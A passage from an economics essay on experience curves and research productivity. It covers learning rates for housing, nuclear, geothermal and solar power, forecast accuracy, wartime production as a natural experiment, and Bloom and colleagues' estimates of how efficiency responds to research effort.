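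Potter concludes that little of what a construction crew learns carries over to the next job, because a typical project has a new team, owner, design and site. In this way, housebuilding resembles an airplane factory that changes its model after every few airplanes. He adds that houses offer fewer gains from scale than power plants or refineries, since doubling the size of a building mostly just doubles what has to be built.

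Housing is a weak test of the experience curve in one respect, because there were only 1.7 doublings in about 70 years. Stricter building codes or better fittings could easily have hidden a cost reduction of a sixth. But the data are much harder to reconcile with a slope of one, which would have cut the cost of a home by more than two-thirds.

Nuclear power has had more doublings but a worse record. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) fitted experience curves to the cost of building power plants per unit of capacity. They found that the cost of nuclear plants fell by 21% with each doubling of capacity before 1967. Since then it has risen by about 15% with each doubling, enough to double the cost after five doublings. They attribute the rise mainly to stricter safety requirements, which made plants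 more complex. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues add that long interruptions in construction may have caused the industry to lose expertise.

Worldwide figures don't show the large differences between countries. Reactors became more expensive to build in the United States and in France, even though France had a large national program with relatively standardized designs. In South Korea, construction costs fell as the country kept building similar reactors. Rising costs therefore aren't inherent in the technology, though South Korea's costs fell gradually, by far less than half with each doubling of output. Estimates also vary widely with the choice of data. The six learning rates for nuclear power in the 2025 review range from −49% to 21%, and McDonald and Schrattenholzer's figure for rich countries between 1975 and 1993 was 5.8%.

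The choice of data matters even more for geothermal power. In Lafond and colleagues' data, its exponent is 0.91, which means that costs nearly halved with each doubling of output, a learning rate of 47%. Pratama and colleagues found that the cost of building geothermal plants nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity, a learning rate of −96%. The only geothermal estimate in the 2025 review is a learning rate of 5%. These studies cover different periods and don't all measure the same cost, but a slope that can change sign between datasets is poor evidence for any general rule.

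The location of a plant probably explains part of the disagreement. Geothermal power costs depend heavily on the site, and developers who have used up the good sites must move to worse ones. Offshore wind has the same problem. Its cost rose by about 7% per doubling of capacity, and Pratama and colleagues point out that developers moved into deeper water, farther from the coast, over that period. Builders may have become better at installing turbines while the job was getting harder.

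The final table brings the data sets together. All the learning rates refer to output, and the shares for the two large collections come from fitted distributions rather than direct counts.

| Data set | Sample | Range of learning rates | Median learning rate (w) | Share at or above w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 products, selected for significant improvement | 5% to 86% | 34% (0.60) | 7 of 51, or 5 of 49 without the two performance measures |
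| Dutton and Thomas, as reported by McDonald and Schrattenholzer | More than 100 studies of individual firms | All below 50% | 19–20% (0.31) | None |
| McDonald and Schrattenholzer | 26 data sets, mostly energy | −11% to 37% | 16–17% (0.26) | None |
| Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues, energy | 519 published estimates | −49% to 73% | Mean of 15% (0.23) | Less than 2% |
| Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues, industry | 226 published estimates | Standard deviation of 19 points | Mean of 11% (0.17) | About 2% |
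| Pratama and colleagues | 10 series for power plants | −96% to 27% | 7% (0.10) | None |
| Dosi and colleagues | 25 selected Indian products | −52% to 29% | 6% (0.09) | None of the 25 |

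## How steady are these curves over time?

Each exponent in the tables above is an average over a product's whole record. A "steady" curve can mean one whose past points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, or one whose slope will stay the same over the next decade. Many products have curves that are steady in the first sense, because cost and cumulative output often both change at a fairly even pace for a dozen years, but planners need curves that are steady in the second sense.

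The economist William Nordhaus proposed a formula in which cost depends on both calendar time and cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues found that it fitted past costs well but gave large and inconsistent errors when they used it to forecast. They take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the formula was flexible enough to match chance patterns in the past data that didn't recur.

### Hindcasting

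A hindcast is a forecast made using only data from before a past date, then scored against what happened next. Nagy and colleagues made hindcasts for 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they picked a starting year, fitted a formula to the earlier costs, and forecast the cost in every later year. They compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, then repeated the process with other starting years.

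They tried six formulas. The first is Wright's law, and the second is a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The third is Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth uses annual output, on the assumption that only scale matters, and the fifth combines annual and cumulative output. The sixth is Nordhaus's, which they left out of the final comparison because it forecast poorly. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

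Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the simple time trend was close behind, since cumulative output usually grows steadily with time. The formula based on annual output was worse at short horizons, and the one that combined annual and cumulative output was worse at long ones. None of these differences is large. Errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas.

Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year, which understates how fast ordinary percentage errors grow. Converting back with the middle of their estimates puts a typical forecast off by about 10% after one year, 55% after ten years and a factor of three after twenty. The hindcasts of Wright's law also use the output that manufacturers actually went on to produce, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

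### Shocks that persist

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the level of cost. This treats each year's departure from the line as temporary, so the forecast for the next year returns straight to the line. In their forecast for solar power, cost drops sharply in the first year because recent costs had been above the trend.

Lafond and colleagues instead model how cost changes from one year to the next. The change in the logarithm of cost equals −w times the change in the logarithm of cumulative output, plus a random shock. If a shock leaves cost 15% above the old line, the next forecast starts from this higher cost and falls at the usual slope, so predicted cost stays 15% above the old line until another shock.

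This is plausible for many causes of cost changes, such as a better production method that stays in use or a safety rule that stays in force. Lafond and colleagues also had statistical reasons. When they fitted levels, about half the products showed a standard warning sign of a spurious relation, and the unexplained variation was generally larger than when they fitted changes. Their records were too short for a rigorous test.

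Persistent shocks make forecasts much less certain. The variance of the forecast error (in logarithms) is approximately the variance of one year's shock, times a correction for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, times

h + h²/n

where h is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from the shocks still to come, one for each year. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which takes the forecast further off course every year.

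For solar modules, a typical yearly shock is about 0.145 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 15%, and the correction is about 1.37. With 40 past changes and a horizon of ten years, the last factor is 10 + 100/40, or 12.5. The variance is then 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.6, so the 95% range extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the central forecast. If a module costs $1 today and cumulative output keeps growing by 37% a year, as it did in the data, the central forecast is 30 cents in ten years. The range runs from 9 cents to 97 cents, so the price might hardly fall.

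Even if the slope were known exactly, the factor would fall only from 3.2 to 2.9, so most of this uncertainty would remain. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) make the same point about time trends, which they tested on 53 technologies. With a record of only ten past changes, the factor for solar would rise to 4.4.

In hindcasts, the errors were about as large as the theory predicted. But Lafond and colleagues found that the best value for the carry-over between years depended on the length of the record and the horizon, which suggests that the model leaves out something that changes over time. A run of shocks in one direction is also indistinguishable from a change of slope in a short record. The hindcasts therefore don't establish that slopes are constant. Farmer and Lafond make the more modest claim that trends do sometimes break, but not so often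 or so badly that forecasting becomes useless.

### Plateaus and cost floors

As Asher pointed out for airframes, the curve for a total cost bends when its components fall at different rates. This matters most when one component doesn't fall at all. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 pays for materials at a constant price, while the other $80 falls by 20% with each doubling of output. The first doubling cuts the total by 16%. After ten doublings the $80 has fallen to $8.60, and the next doubling cuts the total by only 6%. On logarithmic axes the line gradually flattens toward a floor of $20. Forgetting can also produce a plateau, as in Benkard's model of Lockheed.

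A curve can also end because the product changes. The cost of the Model T followed Wright's law closely from 1909 until Ford stopped making the car in the late 1920s, according to McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. Ford's next models performed better and cost more. McNerney and colleagues conclude that an extrapolation may hold only while customers' and regulators' demands on a product stay the same.

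Their main subject, coal power in the United States, had both problems. They combined separate series for fuel, construction, financing and operation to reconstruct its cost from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of a kilowatt-hour fell by 90% after inflation, from about 30 cents to 3 cents. More than half of this fall came from improvements in thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. The first plants converted less than 3%, and by the 1960s the average was about a third.

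Efficiency then stopped improving. Typical designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, and McNerney and colleagues calculate that even a rise from 33% to 43% would cut fuel cost by only 23%. The price of coal had fluctuated for 130 years without a trend. They attribute this to coal being a traded commodity. If its price were predictably going to rise, speculators would buy and store it now, which would raise today's price.

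Construction costs per kilowatt, which had fallen by a factor of more than five, doubled between 1970 and 1987. New pollution rules were one reason, but one estimate attributes only about 15% to sulfur scrubbers and 6% to cooling towers, so the equipment alone explains a small part of the increase. Even if construction costs started falling again, the price of coal would limit how far the cost of electricity could fall. Fuel and capital have contributed about equally to that cost since 1984, with operation and maintenance making up the rest, so even free power plants would cut it by at most about half.

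### Solar prices and the forecasts of the 2000s

Solar modules have no comparable fuel cost, and their price has fallen much further. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of capacity at $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. This fall, by a factor of about 2,330, was far from smooth. In 2005 and 2006, rising silicon prices made solar cells more expensive even as the industry kept growing, so a slope fitted to those years alone would show costs rising with experience.

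Nagy and colleagues made their forecast with data that ended in 2009, soon after this increase. They noted that industry experts expected the increase to be short-lived. They used the trend over time to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for home solar systems in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Large installations typically cost two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8.

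*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses a global average of 5.7 cents for 2020 and cites other estimates of 4.0 and 4.9. The forecast was therefore slightly optimistic but well within its range. In this case, the assumption that costs would return to their earlier trend line worked because the silicon shortage was temporary.

Official projections did far worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the projections were for the cost of solar power systems to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. At the average projected rate, they would have fallen by 23%.

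Many of these models included an experience curve, but the modelers also limited how fast solar could grow and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs have since fallen below many of those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and use none. Coal shows that floors can exist, but its floor came from the price of the fuel, which has a long record, while the solar floors were guesses about a technology that was still improving.

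### Recent checks on past slopes

Way and colleagues also ran the Lafond method on past data for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the record is short and volatile. The results support the method, but the ranges are wide, and the test covers technologies already known in 2022 to have become much cheaper, which a forecaster in 1990 would not have known to pick.

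Meng and colleagues (2021) compared such models with expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made from several past years, against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer.

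However, every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. If slopes were constant and the errors were random, forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. That would also push the errors for different technologies in the same direction, so the six technologies would be much weaker evidence than six independent cases. The steep solar slopes measured since 2010 also suggest that progress sped up.

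Forecasters have also been too optimistic at times. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Experts also revise their views after costs change. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) attributes the experts' expectations partly to the cost reductions of the previous five years. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

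Another approach estimates a technology's learning rate from its design instead of its past costs. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex and how customized each component was, and used the answers to choose a range of learning rates from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. However, producing a range that overlaps with actual costs is easier than predicting a slope.

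Even a correct slope may not be enough to project costs. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), projections for electrolyzers differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience in one region or with one type of machine lowers costs for the others.

### The longest records

Few records are long enough to show whether a slope stays constant over many doublings. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the median record covers only about two doublings of cumulative output, including their allowance for earlier production. Only five of the 51 products cover more than ten. The table gives the number of doublings for those five products and approximate 95% ranges for their learning rates, both calculated from the published estimates.

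| Product | Years of data | Doublings of cumulative output | Experience exponent (w) | Learning rate, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 37 | 33 | 0.68 | 38% (29% to 45%) |
| Transistors | 38 | 31 | 0.85 | 44% (40% to 49%) |
| Photovoltaics | 41 | 18 | 0.38 | 23% (16% to 30%) |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 16 | 0.91 | 47% (36% to 56%) |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 13 | 0.27 | 17% (9% to 24%) |

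Transistors come closest to a constant slope over a long record. Their average is the most precise of the five relative to its size, although the slope could still have changed along the way. The DRAM record covers slightly more doublings, but its price is very volatile, with a typical yearly shock of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, more than twice that of solar modules. Photovoltaics have kept improving over 18 doublings, but with the long swings described above.

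All five are electronic or semiconductor products, so they are weak evidence of how long slopes last for other kinds of goods. They include none of the seven products with an exponent of 1 or more. The longest of those seven records, for phthalic anhydride, covers about 1.4 doublings, and the other six cover less than one each.

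## Does making more cause the improvement?

Transistors have one of the longest and steadiest experience curves on record, but that alone doesn't show that making transistors made them cheaper. The curve would be just as straight if cost fell for reasons unrelated to output, as long as cost and cumulative output both followed steady trends.

### Two trends are enough

Sahal's formula gives the slope of such a curve as w = m/g, the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative output grows. In the data that Lafond and colleagues analyzed, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.498 a year and the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.582. The formula therefore gives a slope of 0.86, and fitting the curve directly gives 0.85. For photovoltaics, both methods give 0.38.

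The formula works equally well when it relates the cost of one product to the output of an unrelated one. Cumulative beer output grew at a rate of 0.146 in the same data. If that trend and the fall in transistor costs held over the same years, the cost of transistors would follow a power law in beer output, with an exponent of 3.4. That is far above one, even though brewing more beer doesn't make transistors cheaper.

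Real output grows less evenly than this, so in principle the variation could be used to test whether cost follows output or just time. But adding up many years of output smooths out most of that variation. For ethylene, the growth rate of annual output typically varied by about 5 percentage points, while that of cumulative output varied by only half a point, which makes the effect of cumulative output hard to separate from the effect of time.

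The evidence from the few products with less steady growth is mixed. For titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, cumulative output predicts yearly cost changes better than a plain time trend does, with a typical error of 7.5% rather than 9.9%. For laser diodes, the time trend is more accurate, with a typical error of 20%, compared with 23% for cumulative output.

### Cheaper goods sell more

Falling costs can also cause output to grow, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that experience curves mix up this effect with learning. His model assumes that price equals cost and that both trends are exponential. It has two equations:

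m = a + b × g

g = d + ε × m

Here b is the true effect of experience, and a is the yearly progress that would happen without it, for example through discoveries in other industries. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Solving the two equations gives the slope that a researcher would measure:

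w = m/g = (a + b × d) / (d + ε × a)

If a = 3%, b = 0.2, d = 5% and ε = 1, cost falls by 5% a year and output grows by 10%. The measured exponent is therefore 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, although the true exponent of 0.2 implies a learning rate of only 13%. A government that paid to double cumulative output in the hope of a 29% saving would get less than half of that. Even if experience had no effect (b = 0), the measured learning rate would be 23%, which is typical for solar panels.

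The measured slope exceeds the true one by a × (1 − bε) / (d + εa). This bias is positive whenever there is some outside progress and bε is below one, which it must be for growth to stay steady. The measured slope therefore overstates the effect of experience. If there is no outside progress (a = 0), the bias is zero, however sensitive customers are to price.

The formula also implies that the measured slope can be one even if nobody learns anything from production. If demand grows only because the product gets cheaper (d = 0), the measured slope is 1/ε, whatever the value of b. With an elasticity of one, customers spend a constant amount on the product, so they buy twice as much when its price halves, and output doubles each time efficiency doubles.

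Researchers can try to separate the effects of cumulative output and time by fitting cost to both. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 37 chemical products and found that costs depended on the industry's cumulative output and investment rather than on time, which is evidence against a pure time trend. But the correlations between his explanatory variables were all above 90%, so the result relies on small differences between series that mostly moved together. A stronger test needs output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost.

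### The wartime experiment

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) treats American arms production in the Second World War as a natural experiment, because orders depended on the fighting far more than on the price of weapons. In 1940, the criteria for placing contracts included price as well as speed and quality. By March 1942, the War Production Board had cut them to three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

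Production also surged, leveled off and then fell, which makes it possible to separate the effect of cumulative output from the effects of time and the current rate of output. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labor needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. If only the current rate of output mattered, labor per car should have risen again when output dropped.

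The study uses three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labor hours, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford vehicles. The second contains an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. Greenwald obtained some of these costs from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for the War Department's contracts. For each dataset, the researchers estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative output and how much with a common time trend.

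| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | w without a time trend | w with a time trend | Share of fall credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 categories | 0.8% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 46% |

In the labor data, cumulative output grew by about 20% a month. Multiplying this by the exponent of 0.22 gives a monthly fall of 4.4%, or two-thirds of the total fall. The time trend accounts for the other third. Once the estimates allow for both cumulative output and the time trend, the current rate of output has almost no effect.

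Overall, these estimates therefore attribute roughly half of the improvement to experience, but the slopes for experience are shallow. The exponent of 0.22 corresponds to a learning rate of 14%, and the exponent for the 523 products corresponds to a rate of only 4%. In the two sets of data on money costs, leaving out time makes the slope almost twice as steep, as Nordhaus's argument predicts.

These estimates are steadier than most. When Nordhaus added a time trend to his own data, some exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. Adding one to the wartime data hardly changed most of the exponents for individual products. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience on them disappears if each category has its own time trend, though the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate. Different assumptions about output before the war also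 change the split between experience and time, but no plausible assumption raises time's share above about 70%.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the time trend represents. In the labor data it is a fall of about 23% a year, much faster than productivity normally grows in peacetime. It probably includes new machinery and wartime research, some of which the government and manufacturers paid for only because the orders were so large. If so, demand also caused part of the improvement credited to time. Experience could also be getting credit for the effects of research, because the study has no product-level data on research. Any improvement that grew along with a product's cumulative output counts as experience, whether workers learned by practice or engineers redesigned the process.

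### Research that follows sales

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by a large American chemical company. They then used the company's detailed cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to find out why some chemicals got cheaper faster than others.

Cost was most strongly related to experience for chemicals on which the company had carried out specific projects, particularly research into the manufacturing process. Production experience generally did not prompt or guide this research. But managers expected chemicals that had sold well to continue selling well, so they expected a larger return from improving the processes for making them.

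Suppose a $500,000 research project would save $1 on each kilogram of a chemical. It is worth funding if the company expects to sell a million kilograms, but not if it expects to sell 100,000. A company that chooses projects this way will do more research on its high-volume products, and their costs will fall faster, even if its operators learn nothing on the job.

This explanation still gives output a causal role, but through expected future output rather than past output. A credible promise to buy a product for ten years could start the research before the factory has made anything. A large past output would do little if everyone expected sales to collapse. The study covers a single firm in an industry where process research is unusually important, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Lieberman's wider sample offers some support, though, since he linked differences in the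 slopes of his 37 chemicals partly to differences in research spending.

### Curves with two inputs

If research and output both matter, a natural step is to put both in the formula. Energy economists call the result a two-factor learning curve:

C = B × X^(−w₁) × R^(−r₁)

X is cumulative output and R is cumulative research effort. The exponent w₁ measures the effect of doubling output with research held fixed, and r₁ measures the effect of doubling research with output held fixed. They generally differ from the w and r that come from fitting each input alone.

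To see why, suppose output grows at a rate g and research at a rate h. Cost then falls at a rate of w₁ × g + r₁ × h. A researcher who counts only output will divide this by g and get

w = w₁ + r₁ × h/g

so the ordinary experience exponent includes part of the effect of research. In the same way, a researcher who counts only research will get r = r₁ + w₁ × g/h, which includes part of the effect of output.

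The effects of output and research are hard to separate for the same reason that the effects of output and time are. In a hypothetical industry, cumulative output grows by 20% a year, cumulative research grows by 10%, and cost falls by 6%. The three pairs of exponents in the table fit this record equally well.

| w₁ (output) | r₁ (research) | Fall in cost if only output doubles | Fall in cost if only research doubles |
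|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 19% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 13% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% | 34% |

The three versions also give the same forecast as long as output and research keep growing at their old rates. Their forecasts differ only when someone changes output or research alone, as a government does when it chooses between subsidizing sales and funding laboratories.

Published estimates are sensitive to this problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that when Papineau studied renewable energy in several countries, adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist found similar drops in some of their estimates. When they also included research, the effect of experience stayed fairly stable, but the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research. A small or insignificant r₁ in such a study is therefore weak evidence that research did little.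 Extra inputs also make forecasts less reliable, as Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts showed for other two-input formulas.

### Solar panels, part by part

Engineering data offer a way around the problem. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke down the cost of a solar module into physical quantities and asked how much each had contributed. In simplified form, their equation is

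cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power × yield)

with the costs and the power measured per wafer, the thin slice of silicon from which a manufacturer makes a cell. Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Plant costs, such as labor and electricity, fall by 17% with each doubling of factory size.

They applied this to typical modules in 1980, 2001 and 2012, which cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. Because many quantities changed at once, they needed a rule for how much of the fall in cost to attribute to each. For each type of cost, they multiplied a representative value for the period by the change in the quantity's logarithm. For example, module efficiency (the share of sunlight that becomes electricity) rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, a change of 0.49 in its logarithm. The representative costs add up to about $12.30,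 and multiplying this by 0.49 attributes about $6 of the $25 fall to efficiency.

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause.

| Change, 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Assigned cause |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency, from 8% to 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price, from $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% | Chip industry until 2001, then scale |
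| Less silicon for a given wafer area | 14% | Research |
| Wafer area, from 90 to 243 square centimeters | 11% | Research |
| Yearly output of a typical plant, from 1 to 1,000 megawatts | 11% | Scale |
| Yield, from 75% to 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other changes in plant costs | −4% | None |

Research accounts for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing for 7%. Learning by doing here means only the small improvements that come from repeating routine production. Assigning improvements to these causes takes judgment, and learning by doing may also have helped with wafer size and silicon use. But even if it caused all of the improvement in both, its share would rise only to about a third.

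The totals also weight the early years heavily, because they divide up the dollars saved. Almost 90% of the dollar saving came before 2001, but only 60% of the halvings in cost did. After 2001, when the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year, scale was about as important as research. Weighting the periods by halvings instead would put research at a little over half of the total, scale at about 30%, and learning by doing still at 7%.

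Demand for solar panels still mattered, because companies build large factories and pay for research when they expect to sell more panels. Kavlak and colleagues assume that half of the gains from research came from private firms, in line with the private share of research spending. They add that half to the gains from scale and practice, and estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would still be about 30%. The 60% estimate depends heavily on the assumed split and on crediting policy with all the private activity that accompanied a growing market.

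In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, the solar pioneer Martin Green (2019) objects to the whole approach, arguing that it overlooks chance combinations of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The cost equation can show that larger factories lowered the cost of a panel, but not whether anyone would have built them if a few people had made different choices.

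### Improvement without production

Technologies can improve without commercial production. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly during periods when none were produced commercially. The improvements came from research and development, in which researchers created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller.

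These cases show that a technology can improve rapidly without production. They can't show how common such progress is or how much production adds once it starts, because Funk and Magee chose only cases where production was absent. An experience exponent has no meaning before commercial production begins, because cumulative output stays at zero while performance rises. Cumulative research effort can still double during that time.

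## What happens when research is counted instead of output?

For most of the technologies economists have studied, efficiency rises by much less than a doubling each time research doubles. Computer chips are the main exception. Most of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compared progress with research effort in chips, four crops, medicine, several hundred American companies and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, a given percentage gain took many more researchers than it once had. The paper didn't report r, but r can be calculated from the equation it applied to each case.

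### The research equation

Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain why US growth had stayed fairly constant while the number of researchers rose. In the form that Bloom and colleagues use, it gives the growth rate of efficiency (A) instead of the absolute improvement per year:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here S is the research effort in a given year and α is a constant. They call the growth rate divided by S "research productivity". It equals α × A^(−β), so β measures how quickly research productivity falls as a technology improves. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once efficiency has doubled. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever, which many theories of economic growth assume.

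For any β above zero, dividing both sides by A^(−β) and integrating over time gives

A^β / β = α × R + constant

where R is cumulative research. If the count of research starts when efficiency was close to zero, the constant is negligible and r = 1/β.

The constant matters when a technology worked reasonably well before anyone did formal research on it, as farming did. Suppose β is 1, efficiency starts at 20, and every 1,000 researcher-years add 10. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises efficiency by a third, from 30 to 40, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 raises it by 89%, from 180 to 340. The slope gets close to one only once research has contributed most of the total efficiency.

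Research productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but r is below one only when β is above one, so research productivity can fall even when r is above one. With a β of 0.2, research productivity drops by 13% each time efficiency doubles, but r is 5, so doubling cumulative research raises efficiency 32-fold. With a β of 3, r is a third, and the same doubling raises efficiency by 26%.

Replacing S with S^λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases a year's progress by only 68%. If research effort grows at a steady rate g, the slope becomes λ/β, because the running total of S^λ grows at λ × g while R grows at g. If effort stays constant, duplication doesn't increase, so the slope is still 1/β.

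Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists don't agree on its value. They also tried 0.75, which reduced the estimated yearly fall in research productivity for chips from 6.8% to 5.1%. That also lowers β by a quarter, so λ/β is still about 5. As long as progress is steady, r hardly depends on the choice of λ.

### Measuring effort and progress

In most cases, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. If spending quadruples while that income doubles, effort has doubled. They call the result the "effective number of researchers", although the spending also covers equipment and materials. One advantage is that less able researchers add less to the total if they earn less.

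The measure of progress differs by case. For chips it is the number of transistors on a processor, and for crops it is the average yield per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. For the whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), the output the country gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives no β for medicine because medicine's measures of progress have no natural growth rate. Life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly, not exponentially, by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The paper therefore compares years of life saved, or new drugs approved, with research spending or the number of scientific publications. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. But a β calculated from these figures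 would depend on the choice of units.

The data also limited the choice of cases. Bloom and colleagues explained that they left out the price of light because too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs (quoted in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). The sample therefore favors technologies whose research is easy to isolate, and nobody knows whether their slopes are typical.

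Of 15,128 publicly traded firms that reported research spending since 1980, Bloom and colleagues kept those with at least three years of growth figures in a decade and data for two decades in a row. They also dropped any decade in which a firm shrank. This left 469 firms with sales data spanning three decades, and research productivity rose in only 12% of them. Dropping the decades of shrinking sales made little difference. When they treated all growth below 1% a year as 1% instead, the sample grew to 986 firms and research productivity fell by 10.3% a year rather than 11.1%.

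### The slopes

The table gives β for every case that has one. Most figures come from the 2017 working paper, but those for the whole economy, the chip industry's TFP and farming as a whole reflect the version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues published in 2020. These three are calculated from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' (2019) *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by removing an extra 1% a year that one of its tables adds to wage growth. The last two columns are also calculated.

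| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r = 1/β | Growth of A ÷ growth of yearly effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Chips, transistors per processor | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Chip industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 | – |
| US farming, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 | – |
| US farming, global research | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 | – |
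| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | None | 1.1 |
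| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Firms' sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Firms' market value | Three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Firms' employment | Three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Firms' sales per worker | Three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

By 1/β, only chip efficiency and the market value of firms double at least once each time research doubles. Market value isn't a measure of efficiency, so chips are the only clear case among the five separate technologies (chips and four crops). Their slope against research is also far steeper than the 0.85 exponent for transistor cost against output, mainly because chip research grew much more slowly than the number of transistors sold.

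The last column gives a cruder estimate, which Erdil and colleagues call "naive". It divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of yearly research effort, much as w = m/g does for output. The two estimates agree only when efficiency grows at a steady rate, as it did for chips.

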